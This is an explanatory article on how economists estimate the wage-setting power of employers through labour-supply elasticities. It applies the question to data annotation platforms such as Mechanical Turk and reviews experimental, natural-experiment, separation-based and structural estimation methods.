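# Estimating the Wage-Setting Power of Data Annotation Platforms from Labour-Supply Elasticities

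## What is wage-setting power, and who could hold it over data annotators?

Data annotation is the human work of labelling, rating and writing the material that AI developers use to train and test their systems. An annotator may outline pedestrians in a photograph, judge which of two chatbot answers is better, or write a worked solution for a model to imitate. Developers buy most of this work from outside firms. Many of these firms run online platforms where people take tasks and are paid by the task, hour or project.

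Complaints about annotators' pay are common, and several authors blame monopsony, an employer's power over wages. Low pay alone does not establish monopsony, because wages can also be low in a fiercely competitive market if many people want the work and have few alternatives. Labour economists therefore ask how many workers an employer would lose if it paid slightly less than before and nobody else changed anything.

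### The elasticity facing one employer

The answer is a number, the firm-specific labour-supply elasticity, usually written η (the Greek letter eta). It is the percentage change in labour supplied to one employer when that employer alone changes its pay by 1%. With L for the labour supplied and w for the wage:

η = ∂log L / ∂log w

The survey *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) defines monopsony power as a finite value of η. In its example, an employer with an η of 2 that cuts wages by 10% loses 20% of its workforce and keeps the other 80% at lower pay.

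The economist Alan Manning opened a 2003 book on wage-setting power by asking what happens when an employer cuts the wage by one cent. Under perfect competition, every worker leaves at once because other employers offer equally good jobs at the old wage, so the labour-supply elasticity η is infinite. For real employers, η is between zero and infinity. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of many kinds of work and found a median estimate of about 2, with most estimates between 1 and 4. They suggest that wage-setting power matters only when η is below roughly 10.

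This definition of "monopsony" differs from the everyday one. Joan Robinson's 1933 book *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* brought the word into economics from Greek roots meaning a single buyer, and many writers still use it for a market with one employer or a handful. Caldwell and colleagues point out that counting employers can lead us to underestimate or overestimate wage-setting power. A firm with many rivals may still be able to cut pay and keep most of its staff, while a very large firm may have little room to do so if its workers regard other jobs as close substitutes. This matters for annotation because no single firm buys all of it.

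### From the elasticity to the wage

A short derivation connects η to pay. Take an employer that posts one wage, w, for everybody, and let R(L) be the revenue it earns with L units of labour. Its profit is

R(L) − w × L

To attract more labour it has to raise w, and because it posts a single rate, the people who already work there get the rise as well. One more unit of labour therefore costs the wage itself plus the rise for everyone else, L × dw/dL. The employer expands until that cost equals the marginal revenue product (MRP), the extra revenue from one more unit of labour:

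MRP = w + L × dw/dL

By the definition of η, the term L × dw/dL equals w/η. So MRP = w × (1 + 1/η), and rearranging gives

w = η/(1+η) × MRP

Suppose that 100 people work for $20 an hour and η is 2. To attract one more worker, an increase of 1%, the employer must raise pay by 0.5%, or 10 cents. The new worker costs about $20 an hour and the raise for the other 100 costs $10, so the employer stops hiring when another worker would bring in about $30. The employer then pays about $20 for work that brings in $30, so the markdown, the share of the MRP that the worker does not receive, is about one third. In general, the markdown equals 1/(1+η).

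| η | Workers lost after a 1% pay cut | Share of MRP paid | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 9% |

Some papers divide the gap by the wage instead of by the MRP, which makes the markdown 1/η. If η is 2, the markdown for the same worker on the same pay is 50% rather than 33%.

The lowest value in the table comes from *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018), which estimates η at around 0.1 for the firms and researchers who post tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Under the rule, their workers would receive about a tenth of what their labour earns. But the rule holds only for an employer that maximises profit, posts the same rate to all, attracts labour only through pay and faces no constraint except labour supply. An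 employer that could pay each person a different rate, for instance, could hire a newcomer without raising the others' pay.

An employer may also have power and leave it unused. In the example above, a legal minimum wage of $30 would oblige the employer to pay the full MRP. Its η would still be finite, since a pay cut would leave it with most of its staff, and if the legislature repealed the minimum, pay could fall back towards $20. Caldwell and colleagues call such power latent. Employers may also leave power unused through carelessness. The IMF's *Labor Market Models Paint an Incomplete Picture* (2024) notes that hourly wages bunch at round numbers, with exactly $10.00 the most common for a long period. This pattern fits employers who have some freedom over pay and do not calculate the most profitable rate to the cent. The elasticity measures how far an employer could hold pay below the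 MRP, but separate evidence is needed on how it actually sets pay, which economists call its conduct.

### Where the power comes from

If only a few firms buy a certain kind of labour, a worker who leaves one of them has few other employers to choose from. In the standard model of such a market, the Cournot model, jobs are interchangeable and searching for one takes no time, effort or money. A firm's η then equals the market-level elasticity (the response of total labour supply when all employers change pay together) divided by the firm's share of employment. If the market-level elasticity is 0.5, a firm's η is 2 when it employs a quarter of the workers and 0.5 when it employs all of them.

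Employers can also have wage-setting power when there are many of them, because people value jobs differently. One annotator may prefer transcribing speech to drawing boxes around cars, while another wants tasks that fit around childcare. People who prefer a job for reasons other than its wage will accept a somewhat lower wage to keep it. An employer that cannot tell who these people are can therefore cut its posted rate and lose only the workers who are less attached to the job. Caldwell and colleagues think this is probably the main source of employers' power in general. Dube and colleagues favoured the same explanation for Mechanical Turk, which has many employers and lists all the tasks in one place. Its tasks still differ in how long they take, how dull they are and how reliably the employer approves payment.

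The remaining source of wage-setting power is the difficulty of searching for work. Workers cannot leave for a better job unless they know about it, and finding one takes time. Online markets have not removed this problem, though Peter Kuhn, reviewing Manning's book in 2004, expected information technology to reduce it. Dube and colleagues observed that Mechanical Turk workers could not sort tasks by actual hourly earnings. Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, posted a simple map task on Mechanical Turk for five weeks in 2014 and asked the 4,856 people who did it how they had found it. Almost half had come through outside discussion forums, where workers trade tips about good tasks and bad employers. Workers also use forums to chat, so the figure measures search costs only loosely, but it suggests that the site's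 own listings gave workers too little information.

### From the client to the annotator

The work is broader than the word "labelling" implies. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, the German development agency, describes its stages. Workers collect and clean text, images, audio and video. Others annotate it: they classify the sentiment or intent of a sentence, trace objects for self-driving cars, or transcribe and tag speech. Once a model exists, evaluators check its outputs for accuracy, safety and coherence, and developers use those judgements to correct it. The cycle then repeats, because new situations arise and models drift. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) reports that it took more than 50,000 people to label the 14 million images in ImageNet, the picture collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision.

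At least one other firm usually operates between the client that wants the data and the annotator who produces it. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, reports that in its sample Amazon appeared to work with 18 data firms, and Google and Microsoft with 15 each. The work can also pass through several subcontractors. In consultations that GIZ describes, participants from Africa said that these layers made it hard for workers to tell who was responsible for their wages.

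Economists face the same difficulty as those workers, because the η in the wage rule is specific to whoever sets the rate. Three arrangements for setting the rate are common.

On Mechanical Turk, clients set the pay. A client, called a requester, posts a batch of identical tasks with a price on each, and workers search the listings and choose which tasks to do. According to Kingsley and colleagues, the requester then reviews the finished work and approves or rejects it, and Amazon passes on payment only for approved tasks. Workers have no way to negotiate. Amazon does not set task prices, but it decides who may join and which workers qualify for tasks open only to a select group.

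Specialised platforms set annotators' pay rates themselves. *Humans in the AI loop*, by the campaign group Privacy International, distinguishes general marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk from platforms dedicated to labelling, such as Surge AI and Scale AI. A client orders a dataset or a stream of ratings from a dedicated platform. The platform recruits annotators, often trains or tests them, decides who gets which tasks and posts an hourly or project rate. The client may never see what the annotators earn. *Where does AI come from?* cites earlier research that found a shift from pure marketplaces towards these full-service platforms.

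The remaining arrangement is outsourcing. Companies such as Sama in Kenya and Uganda, or CloudFactory in Nepal, employ annotators in the ordinary sense. Their staff typically work for wages in an office under supervisors, and many are on short contracts. GIZ lists further variants, including Microsoft's internal task system and an Uber pilot that offers labelling tasks to drivers in 12 Indian cities. These categories are also unreliable, since GIZ names Appen as an example of a platform while SOMO places it among the outsourcing firms. For measuring power over pay, who sets the annotator's rate matters more than the firm's category.

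The length of the chain also affects the other half of the rule. If a client pays a platform $40 for an hour of annotation that is worth $100 to the client, and the platform pays the annotator $20, the platform's MRP is at most $40 and its markdown is at most 50%. The remaining $60 of the data's value to the client depends on the deal between the client and the platform, which the annotators' elasticity does not directly affect.

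### Three levels of elasticity

In annotation, "the employer's elasticity" can therefore refer to three quantities. One is the elasticity of labour supply to a single requester when only that requester changes its price. Another is the elasticity of supply to a platform when pay changes across that platform and nowhere else. The broadest is the market-level elasticity, which measures how supply to annotation as a whole responds when every buyer changes pay together.

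In a hypothetical example, 100 people do tasks for one requester, and 40 leave when it cuts pay by 10%. Thirty go to other requesters on the same platform, six go to other platforms, and four take up different work or stop working. The requester's η is therefore 4. If every requester on the platform makes the same cut, workers gain nothing by moving between them, so only about ten leave and the elasticity facing the platform is 1. If all platforms make the cut together, only the last four leave, and the elasticity is 0.4. Under the simple rule, the lone requester would pay 80% of the MRP, a platform that set every rate on its site would pay 50%, and a cartel of all platforms would pay 29%.

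The survey by Caldwell and colleagues gives the general version of this sum. They split the elasticity facing one firm into the workers it wins from or loses to each rival, the workers who move in or out of employment, and any effect of pay on how many people notice the job. Without rivals, only the market-level part remains, which is why workers normally respond more strongly to one firm's pay than to the whole market's.

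The gap between market-level and firm-level elasticities can be very wide. Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues (2022), in *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets*, cite a study by José Azar and co-authors of applications on the American job site CareerBuilder. It found a market-level elasticity of about 0.6 and a firm-level elasticity of about 5.8. Under the rule, the firm-level figure implies a markdown of 15%, whereas using the market-level figure by mistake would give 62%.

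Researchers have confused the levels at which labour supply is measured on Mechanical Turk itself. In 2011 John Horton, David Rand and Richard Zeckhauser published an early experiment there that was meant to measure how labour supply in the online market responds to pay. Dube and colleagues later pointed out that the design had captured the supply of workers to one requester for one task. A worker who turned down the experimenters' offer counted as lost labour, even though they were free to take any other task on the site.

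An annotator's alternatives also differ by level. An annotator who leaves a single requester can turn to the next listing on the page. Leaving a platform means moving to another one, which may require a new application, new tests and an unknown wait for tasks. Leaving annotation altogether means relying on whatever the local economy offers. GIZ describes a workforce of mostly people aged 20 to 35, many with degrees, who cannot find suitable employment where they live. If that is right, the market-level elasticity may well be lower in Nairobi than in Chicago, even for identical tasks at identical pay.

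A platform can affect requesters' wage-setting power without setting pay rates itself. Amazon decides how workers search and what they learn about requesters, and both affect how readily workers move between requesters. Dube and colleagues speculated that Amazon's own strength as a marketplace allowed it to keep an inefficient design. They added that if requesters are quicker than workers to leave the site, Amazon may do best by letting requesters keep most of the gains. They did not test either idea directly. Duch-Brown and colleagues came closer to a direct test with two years of data from PeoplePerHour, a British freelance site. Partway through that period, the site began requiring employers to state the level of experience they wanted, as a signal of what they would pay. The elasticity of labour supply fell after the change. This fits the view that a site's rules help determine how much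 power its employers have, although a before-and-after comparison on one site cannot rule out every other cause.

### Who calls annotation a monopsony, and on what evidence

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes the most prominent claim, and one of the newest. It presents data labelling as a clear example of monopsony, in which "a few large companies are the main source of jobs" for many AI workers. It concludes that AI companies pay workers less than the workers add to total value, in other words, less than their marginal revenue product (MRP). It names Scale AI, Sama, CloudFactory and Appen as examples of these companies but does not give their market shares.

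The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The World Bank made no estimate of its own. Its endnote cites a general review of monopsony research and the 2020 journal version of the Mechanical Turk study by Dube and colleagues. That study measured the supply of labour to individual requesters on a marketplace for very small tasks. The four named companies instead run their own workforces or set their own rates, so their power depends on a different elasticity. In the same chapter, the Bank defines monopsony by the number of buyers, which is the older usage. It also attributes low wages partly to the large global supply of workers, which would lower wages even under perfect competition.

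Kingsley and colleagues also started from concentration, describing "monopsonistic or oligopsonistic features" on Mechanical Turk in 2015 (oligopsony means a few buyers). In listings from one day in August 2014, they found that 10% of requesters had posted 98% to 99% of the tasks. This figure measures the share of tasks, not pay or hours, and a single batch could contain almost 40,000 tiny tasks. Kingsley and colleagues did not estimate an elasticity, and they said they could not show that requesters paid less than workers' marginal product.

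Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, goes further and calls annotation "a form of platform monopsony" in which a few dominant firms control access to wages and hours. Mushro surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America, recruiting them through online worker communities and referrals from participants. Their accounts of low pay and empty task lists are useful evidence about conditions, but not about how many annotators would leave if a platform paid less. Of the respondents, 71% had two or more jobs, so at least some had other income to fall back on. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation company.

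Elasticities have been estimated for related markets. Besides the Mechanical Turk figure, Duch-Brown and colleagues estimated an elasticity between 0.06 and 0.15 for PeoplePerHour, using more than 428,000 projects. The two results are surprisingly close, given that PeoplePerHour is a site for skilled freelancers who can bargain over price, and about half of its projects are design and web development. But PeoplePerHour is not an annotation platform, and its estimate, like the Mechanical Turk one, measures how workers respond to individual employers' projects. For a company such as Scale AI or Surge AI, the relevant quantity is the supply of annotators to the whole platform, which neither study measured.

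## How do researchers estimate the elasticity facing one employer?

Pay rates and headcount alone do not show how the supply of annotators to a platform such as Scale AI responds to pay, because headcount also changes for other reasons. A platform may raise pay because annotators are leaving, and its records would then show higher pay alongside a smaller workforce. Another may pay little and still grow because its tasks are interesting.

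Researchers look for changes in one employer's pay that are unrelated to how attractive the job is in other respects. When they can't find any, they infer the elasticity, η, indirectly from who leaves, from what workers produce, or from a model of how workers choose where to work. The estimates vary considerably with the method.

### Randomised pay

The most direct method is an experiment. An employer randomly offers different pay rates to similar people and counts how many in each group take the job or stay in it. The researcher then regresses the log of labour supplied on the log of pay, and the slope is the elasticity, η. Because the rates are assigned at random, the groups should not differ in other ways. The employer must also hold everything except pay constant, which is hard because a local manager with a low rate to offer may advertise more widely or accept weaker candidates to fill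 the posts.

Caldwell and colleagues call a Mexican experiment, published by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi in 2013, arguably the cleanest example. A federal development programme recruited staff at randomly varied salaries, and the researchers recorded how pay affected the pool of applicants and the share of chosen candidates who accepted. Combining the two effects gave an η of 2.15. Few employers agree to similar experiments, because unequal pay for the same job looks unfair and is awkward to administer. The existing experiments come from rather unusual labour markets, including Mechanical Turk and Uber.

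Most experiments are also short, and workers need time to change employers. Caldwell and colleagues cite work by Bassier and Manning in which the short-run elasticity equals the long-run elasticity multiplied by the quit rate. In their setting, η was between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run. A week-long trial may therefore overstate the power an employer would have if it kept pay low for years.

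Surveys are a cheaper substitute. Researchers describe hypothetical jobs that differ in pay and other features and ask people which they would take. They can vary the pay far beyond its current range, or ask separately about next month and next year, without rival employers reacting. People may not do what they say, but Caldwell and colleagues point to a study of working arrangements by Mas and Pallais in which survey answers and a field experiment gave consistent elasticities.

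### A pay rule that hits one employer

Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which a law or company policy raises pay at one employer but not at its competitors. They compare the change in labour supplied to that employer with the change in pay. The main assumptions are that the employer changed nothing else at the same time and that its competitors did not change their pay.

In the classic case, the Nurse Pay Act of 1990 changed how American hospitals for military veterans set nurses' wages. The resulting raises varied by area and applied to only one employer in each local market. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs found that employment of nurses hardly rose, which implied an η of about 0.1 and, taken literally, enormous wage-setting power. But nearby hospitals also raised their wages, and those closest to the veterans' hospital raised them most. This gave nurses elsewhere less reason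 to move, so the measured response was probably smaller than if rivals had not raised theirs. The estimate also assumes that the veterans' hospitals would have hired every suitable nurse who applied. A hospital with a fixed budget might have hired no more nurses at the higher wage, however many applied.

Datta's study of London gave a very different result. Between 2010 and 2018, several London boroughs adopted living-wage rules that raised pay at one large private company but at almost none of its competitors. Datta found that a 1% pay rise increased recruitment by about 3% and reduced the rate of leaving by about 1.6%, which add up to an η of 4.6. Caldwell and colleagues have some doubt about adding the two figures, because the recruitment measure includes offers that workers turned down.

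Both studies used a pay rule, so the choice of method does not explain the gap between their results. Estimates from other studies of this type vary just as widely. Caldwell and colleagues report an implied η of about 2 at large American retailers that adopted their own minimum wages, and about 17 at a warehouse company that introduced a $15 minimum after the pandemic. Some of the variation must reflect real differences between jobs, since a warehouse worker with several similar warehouses nearby can leave far more easily than a specialist nurse.

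### A demand shock to one firm

A firm that suddenly has more work must attract more labour. If it can do so only by paying more, its expansion traces out the labour-supply curve, and η is the percentage rise in employment divided by the percentage rise in pay. Kroft and co-authors applied this method to American construction firms that bid for government contracts. Winning an auction gives a firm extra work that its competitors do not get. They compared the responses of employment and pay and estimated η at about 4.

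The weak point is the assumption that higher pay alone brought in the new workers. A firm with a large new contract may also advertise harder, call former employees or improve conditions. Employment then rises by more than the pay increase alone would cause, so the estimate of η is too high. Kroft and co-authors checked for changes in benefits and safety and found none. Many studies lack the data for such a check.

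The shock should also hit one firm and not its whole market, but researchers often relax this requirement. Burga, Cespedes and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Technologies, Labor Markets, and Wage Inequality*, studied Pix, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020. Pix cut the cost of taking payments, which helped small shops and service businesses most. Where more people had mobile phones, employment in small establishments rose by 1.7% and wages by 0.4%. The ratio of the two gives an η of about 4, which matches the figure for construction. But Pix reached many small firms at once, so a worker at one of them would have seen pay rise at similar firms too. The ratio therefore lies somewhere between the elasticity facing one employer and the market-level elasticity.

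In annotation, a large order from an AI developer would be a natural shock of this kind. The same problem would arise if the developer ordered from several platforms in the same month.

### Separations, doubled

Payroll records show who left a job and what they earned, but seldom who considered the job and went elsewhere. Many researchers therefore estimate only how pay affects departures and work out the rest. The reasoning starts from an employer of stable size. If R people join each month and a fraction s of the staff leaves, the workforce settles at

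L = R / s

With ten joining and 5% leaving, for instance, it settles at 200. Both R and s depend on pay. In percentage terms, the response of L is the response of recruitment minus the response of separations:

η = η(R) − η(S)

The separation elasticity η(S) is normally negative, because better-paid workers leave less often. Alan Manning's 2003 book made the method practical by linking recruitment to separations. A worker who leaves one employer for better pay is usually recruited by another, so in a steady-state market, pay should affect recruitment about as strongly as it affects leaving. Then η(R) = −η(S), and η = −2η(S). If a 1% rise in pay cuts the rate of leaving by 1%, η is 2.

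Most estimates of η use this shortcut. Of the 1,320 that Sokolova and Sorensen (2020) collected from 53 studies in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, 868 came from separations. But doubling can mislead. In the London study, doubling Datta's separation elasticity of −1.6 would have given an η of 3.2, well short of the 4.6 that came from measuring both recruitment and separations. The shortcut also assumes a stable workforce, which poorly describes employers whose work arrives in bursts.

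Even at stable firms, differences in workers' ability can make η look too low. Unusually capable workers tend to earn more and receive more outside offers, so they may leave often despite their high pay, which hides the effect of pay on everyone else. Some researchers address this by using only pay differences set by a union contract, since these do not depend on the individual's ability.

### Production functions

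Researchers can also estimate the MRP and use the wage rule to deduce η from the gap between the MRP and the wage. Suppose that across similar firms a 1% increase in labour raises revenue by 0.3%, and that wages are 20% of revenue. The MRP is then 0.3 times revenue per worker, and the wage is 0.2 times revenue per worker. Workers therefore receive two thirds of their MRP, which implies an η of 2 under the wage rule.

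Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein applied this approach to American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2014. Wages averaged about 65% of MRP, a markdown of 35%, which corresponds to an η of about 1.9. The gap between pay and productivity narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has since widened.

This calculation infers η from the markdown without observing how workers respond to pay. The inference fails if firms pay extra to encourage effort or bargain with a union. Researchers must also assume a form for the production function and separate power over workers from power over customers, since a firm that can charge high prices also has a large gap between revenue and costs. Caldwell and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of these methods by Fernald and co-authors, who found many of the results sensitive to modelling choices and measurement error. Estimation is even harder in services, where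 output is hard to count, and a labelled dataset has no standard unit of quality.

### Modelling the choice among employers

Economists have long estimated how buyers switch between brands of car or breakfast cereal when one price changes. *Estimating Labor Market Power* (Azar, Berry and Marinescu, 2022) applies the same methods to workers choosing among jobs. These methods require more assumptions than an experiment, but they can estimate the elasticity for every employer in a market at once, along with the market-level elasticity.

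The model gives each worker i a value, or utility, for working at employer j, which belongs to a group g of similar employers:

u(i,j) = δ(j) + ζ(i,g) + (1−σ) ε(i,j)

δ(j) = β log w(j) + γ x(j) + ξ(j)

The term δ(j) is the employer's value to the average worker. It depends on the wage w(j), on features the researcher observes, x(j), such as firm size, and on features the researcher does not, ξ(j), such as how supervisors treat people. The coefficient β measures how much workers care about pay. The other two terms are the worker's personal tastes, ζ for a whole group of employers and ε for one employer.

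The number σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how readily workers switch employers within a group. At σ = 0, the grouping has no effect on their choices. As σ approaches 1, workers treat employers in the same group as almost interchangeable.

Each worker picks the option with the highest value, and one option is to choose none of these employers. If tastes follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the model becomes what economists call a nested logit, and the choices of all workers add up to a simple equation:

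log s(j) − log s(0) = β log w(j) + γ x(j) + σ log s(j|g) + ξ(j)

Here s(j) is the share of all potential workers who choose employer j, s(0) is the share who choose no employer, and s(j|g) is employer j's share of the workers in its group. All three shares are observable, so researchers can estimate β and σ by regression.

The left side measures how popular the employer is compared with staying out altogether.

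#### From the equation to the elasticity

Differentiating the shares with respect to the employer's own wage gives the elasticity it faces:

η(j) = β [ 1/(1−σ) − σ/(1−σ) × s(j|g) − s(j) ]

A hypothetical annotation platform has 30% of the annotators in its group, say those who check medical text, and 6% of everyone who could do this work. If β is 1 and σ is 0.5, the first term in the brackets is 2. Subtracting 0.30 for the platform's share of its group and 0.06 for its share of all potential workers gives an η of 1.64. Under the simple rule, the markdown is 1/2.64, or 38%.

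In this model, larger platforms have more wage-setting power because the deductions grow with a platform's share of workers. The platform has 6% of potential workers and 30% of its group, so the group has 20% of potential workers. If one platform took over the entire group, s(j|g) would be 1 and s(j) would be 0.20, so η would fall to 0.8, for a markdown of 56%. This would also be the group's market-level elasticity, because workers could only move into or out of the group.

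#### Why the regression needs instruments

An ordinary regression would get both β and σ wrong. The wage causes bias because it is related to unobserved features of the job. Employers with pleasant conditions may pay less, and demanding jobs may pay more. In an example from Azar and colleagues, vacancies for senior accountants offer higher pay than those for junior accountants but attract fewer applications, probably because fewer people expect to get them. In a simple regression, higher pay would therefore appear to reduce applications.

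The problem with the within-group share is more mechanical. An employer that workers like for unobserved reasons will have a large share of its group as a result, so the estimate of σ will reflect popularity that is due to ξ(j).

The remedy is an instrument, a variable that shifts the wage or the within-group share but is otherwise unrelated to the unobserved features of the job. In *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?*, Luparello (2025) needed instruments for both because the data on Indian vehicle plants recorded each plant's employment, not individual workers' choices. The instruments were the number of vehicle plants in each state, material prices, white-collar wages, and combinations of these. More plants in a state means a smaller share for each, whatever its working conditions. Material prices and white-collar wages change a plant's demand for manual labour without changing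 how pleasant it is to work there. For temporary workers, using the instruments reduced the estimate of σ from 0.60 to 0.25 and raised the wage coefficient from 0.005 to 0.009, resulting in a markdown of about 40%.

#### Applications on CareerBuilder

Azar and colleagues had richer data, which covered individual applications that unemployed people made on the site between April and June 2012. They defined a market as one detailed occupation in one commuting zone, such as registered nurses in one city and its surroundings, and kept 822 of these markets. The average market had 50 vacancies and 732 job seekers.

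They estimated the model in stages. First, they estimated a value for each vacancy from which vacancies people applied to within a market, given what else was on offer that week and how far away each job was. This value is much like an application count adjusted for the competition. Next, they used data on who applied in the market at all in a given week to estimate how readily people substituted between that market and everything outside it. Finally, they regressed each vacancy's value on its posted wage. Only this last stage required instruments. They did not need one for the within-group share because they could see individual choices.

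Even before the analysis included wages, the results showed that applicants value the same vacancy differently. Only about a third of the variation in vacancies' value within a market was common to all applicants. Distance from home explained another 18%, and individual fit explained the rest.

Azar and colleagues tried several instruments for the wage. The table gives the median elasticity of applications to a firm in the simpler version of their model, which uses the same β and σ for all markets. Each range covers estimates with and without controls for job titles. In the last two rows, the ranges also cover different choices of which other markets to count.

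| Instrument for the wage | Why it should shift pay | Elasticity of applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Number of rival firms' vacancies | More rivals push pay up | 9.2 to 11.7 |
| Number of rival vacancies and size of rival firms | As above, with more detail on the rivals | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| The firm's average pay in other markets | Many firms keep pay similar across places | 0.9 to 1.7 |
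| Typical pay in the other markets where the firm hires | Competition elsewhere raises the firm's pay here too | 2.1 to 4.9 |

They preferred the last instrument because a firm's own pay elsewhere may be correlated with unusually good or bad conditions at all its sites, whereas typical pay in those places depends mainly on other employers. As a further precaution, they excluded the same occupation and neighbouring areas. When β and σ could differ between urban and rural areas and between high- and low-skilled jobs, the median firm faced an application elasticity of 2.4.

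Azar and colleagues get their published figure of 4.8 by doubling the elasticity of applications. They assume that pay affects hiring as strongly as it affects applications, and they double the result on the same steady-state reasoning that researchers apply to separations. They describe the evidence for these steps as "not overwhelming". In the Mexican experiment, for example, higher pay increased both applications and the rate at which candidates accepted offers, so hires could rise by more than applications. The corresponding market-level elasticity was about 0.5. The slightly different CareerBuilder figures that Duch-Brown and colleagues cite appear to come from an earlier version of the study. Azar and colleagues report a markdown of 21% of the wage, which is about 17% of MRP.

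The estimates depend more on the choice of instrument than their reported precision suggests. Doubling the lowest and highest instrumented estimates in the table gives values of η from 1.8 to 23, or markdowns from 36% to 4%. A reader who distrusts the preferred instrument could use the same data to argue that employers have either strong or negligible wage-setting power.

Two further assumptions would matter for annotation. The researcher must decide which employers form a group, and can't rely on commuting zones when the work is online. The researcher must also assume how employers set wages to get from η to pay, and Roussille and Scuderi (2026) show how to test that assumption. For the unionised permanent workers in the Indian plants, Luparello found a markdown of 10% under bargaining. If the plants had posted wages instead, the same supply estimates would have implied a markdown of 20%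 to 30%.

### How far the results agree

Caldwell and colleagues took one central estimate from each of their 73 studies and sorted the estimates by method. The last column of the table shows the markdown implied by each median under the simple rule.

| Method | Studies | Mean η | Median η | Markdown at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 7 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 32% |
| Pay change at one employer | 16 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 41% |
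| Demand shock | 9 | 4.14 | 3.87 | 21% |
| Production function | 6 | 3.02 | 2.23 | 31% |
| Calibrated model | 5 | 2.19 | 1.73 | 37% |
| No experiment or shock | 26 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 40% |

Economists choose a calibrated model's parameters so that it reproduces known facts about a labour market. The bottom row is mostly older studies that compared pay with separations or applications and adjusted for the factors the researchers could observe.

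The mean across all the studies is 3.0, well above the median of about 2. The table's rows include only 69 studies and average about 2.3, so the difference probably comes from a few estimates above 10.

The mean estimate from demand-shock studies is about twice the mean from experiments or from studies of pay changes, as one would expect if growing firms also recruit harder. The short duration of many experiments may also explain part of the gap. But there are only seven experiments and nine demand-shock studies, and they cover different jobs in different countries. Nobody has run all the methods on the same workers, so readers cannot tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the market.

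Sokolova and Sorensen instead counted every estimate that a study reported. Their median of 1.7 is close to that of the later review, but their mean is 10.6 because of 180 estimates from studies that reverse the usual regression. These studies measure how much pay rises with the size of the workforce and take the reciprocal, which is very large if pay barely rises. One such estimate was 999.9, with a standard error of 6,666.6. The median response of pay to workforce size was 0.07, which corresponds to an η of about 14, while the median of the more direct estimates was 1.4.

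Part of this gap is probably bias. A firm that people like for reasons other than pay can have a large workforce without high wages, so pay seems to have little to do with size. The gap narrows but does not close when researchers use a credible source of variation. Sokolova and Sorensen also discuss a possibility from Tucker's work, that employers may have less power over people they are trying to hire than over people who already work for them and have acquired skills specific to the firm. In the journal version of *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (2021), they add that minimum wages, union contracts and other institutions may stop firms from using much of the power that the direct estimates reveal.

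### Publication bias

A negative η would mean that workers leave when pay rises. Researchers who get this result tend to suspect a mistake and try another specification, but an estimate that is too high by the same amount doesn't make them suspicious. If negative results go unpublished, the average published estimate is too high.

Sokolova and Sorensen tested the direct estimates for selective reporting. Without it, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the true value, and an estimate's size should be unrelated to its standard error. They found that the less precise estimates were larger and rarely negative. They then regressed the estimates on their standard errors to estimate roughly what a perfectly precise study would find. The results ranged from 0.55 to 4.0 depending on how they weighted the studies, compared with an uncorrected average of 4.8. A more elaborate method gave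 a corrected average of only 0.16 and suggested that negative results were over 20 times less likely to appear than clearly positive ones. These tests can mislead if some research designs produce both larger estimates and larger standard errors, but the pattern remained when Sokolova and Sorensen controlled for the design.

Correcting for publication bias therefore lowers η and makes employers look more powerful, since employer power is greatest when η is zero. This is easy to get backwards because in most fields the correction shrinks the effect that researchers hoped to find. Fernández Salguero (2025) concludes in *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* that corrected effects generally tend towards zero.

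Fernández Salguero also reports Sokolova and Sorensen's "best-practice" elasticity of about 7.1, which implies a markdown of about 12% and points towards more competitive markets. Sokolova and Sorensen predicted what an ideal study would find, using a regression that relates each estimate to 23 features of the study behind it. Their ideal study has a large and fairly recent dataset, appears in a leading journal and does not report selectively. The correction for publication bias cannot explain why the predicted elasticity is high, but several of these choices could push it up. In their main regression, estimates in leading journals were about 3.6 higher than others, although the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when each study had equal weight.

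The review and the meta-analysis share much of their evidence and differ mainly in which studies they treat as most reliable. For a worker whose labour brings in $30 an hour, the simple rule gives a wage of about $20 at the review's median, about $26 at the best-practice figure, and about $4 at the lowest of the corrected averages.

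## What did the studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk find?

Dube and colleagues estimate that η on Mechanical Turk was around 0.1, which means that a requester who doubled the price of a task would attract only about 7% more labour. They used data from about 645,000 batches of tasks and five experiments with randomised pay. They set out the full results in a 2018 working paper and give the same overall figure in the 2020 journal version.

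### A marketplace with posted prices

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and closed it on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Each listing gave a price, a short description and a time limit, and anyone who met the requester's conditions could usually preview the work and start at once. Many tasks paid a few cents. Typical tasks were tagging images, transcribing audio and checking websites for pornography.

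Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). EAAMO's *Online Labor Markets II* (2017), the notes from a seminar with Dube's co-author Siddharth Suri, put the active workforce at about 10,000 people a month, half of whom turned over within six months.

During the years that Dube and colleagues studied, requesters could limit a batch to workers in certain countries or with a good approval record, but had few ways to pay two people different amounts for the same task. Pay on Mechanical Turk was therefore close to the single posted rate that the wage rule assumes.

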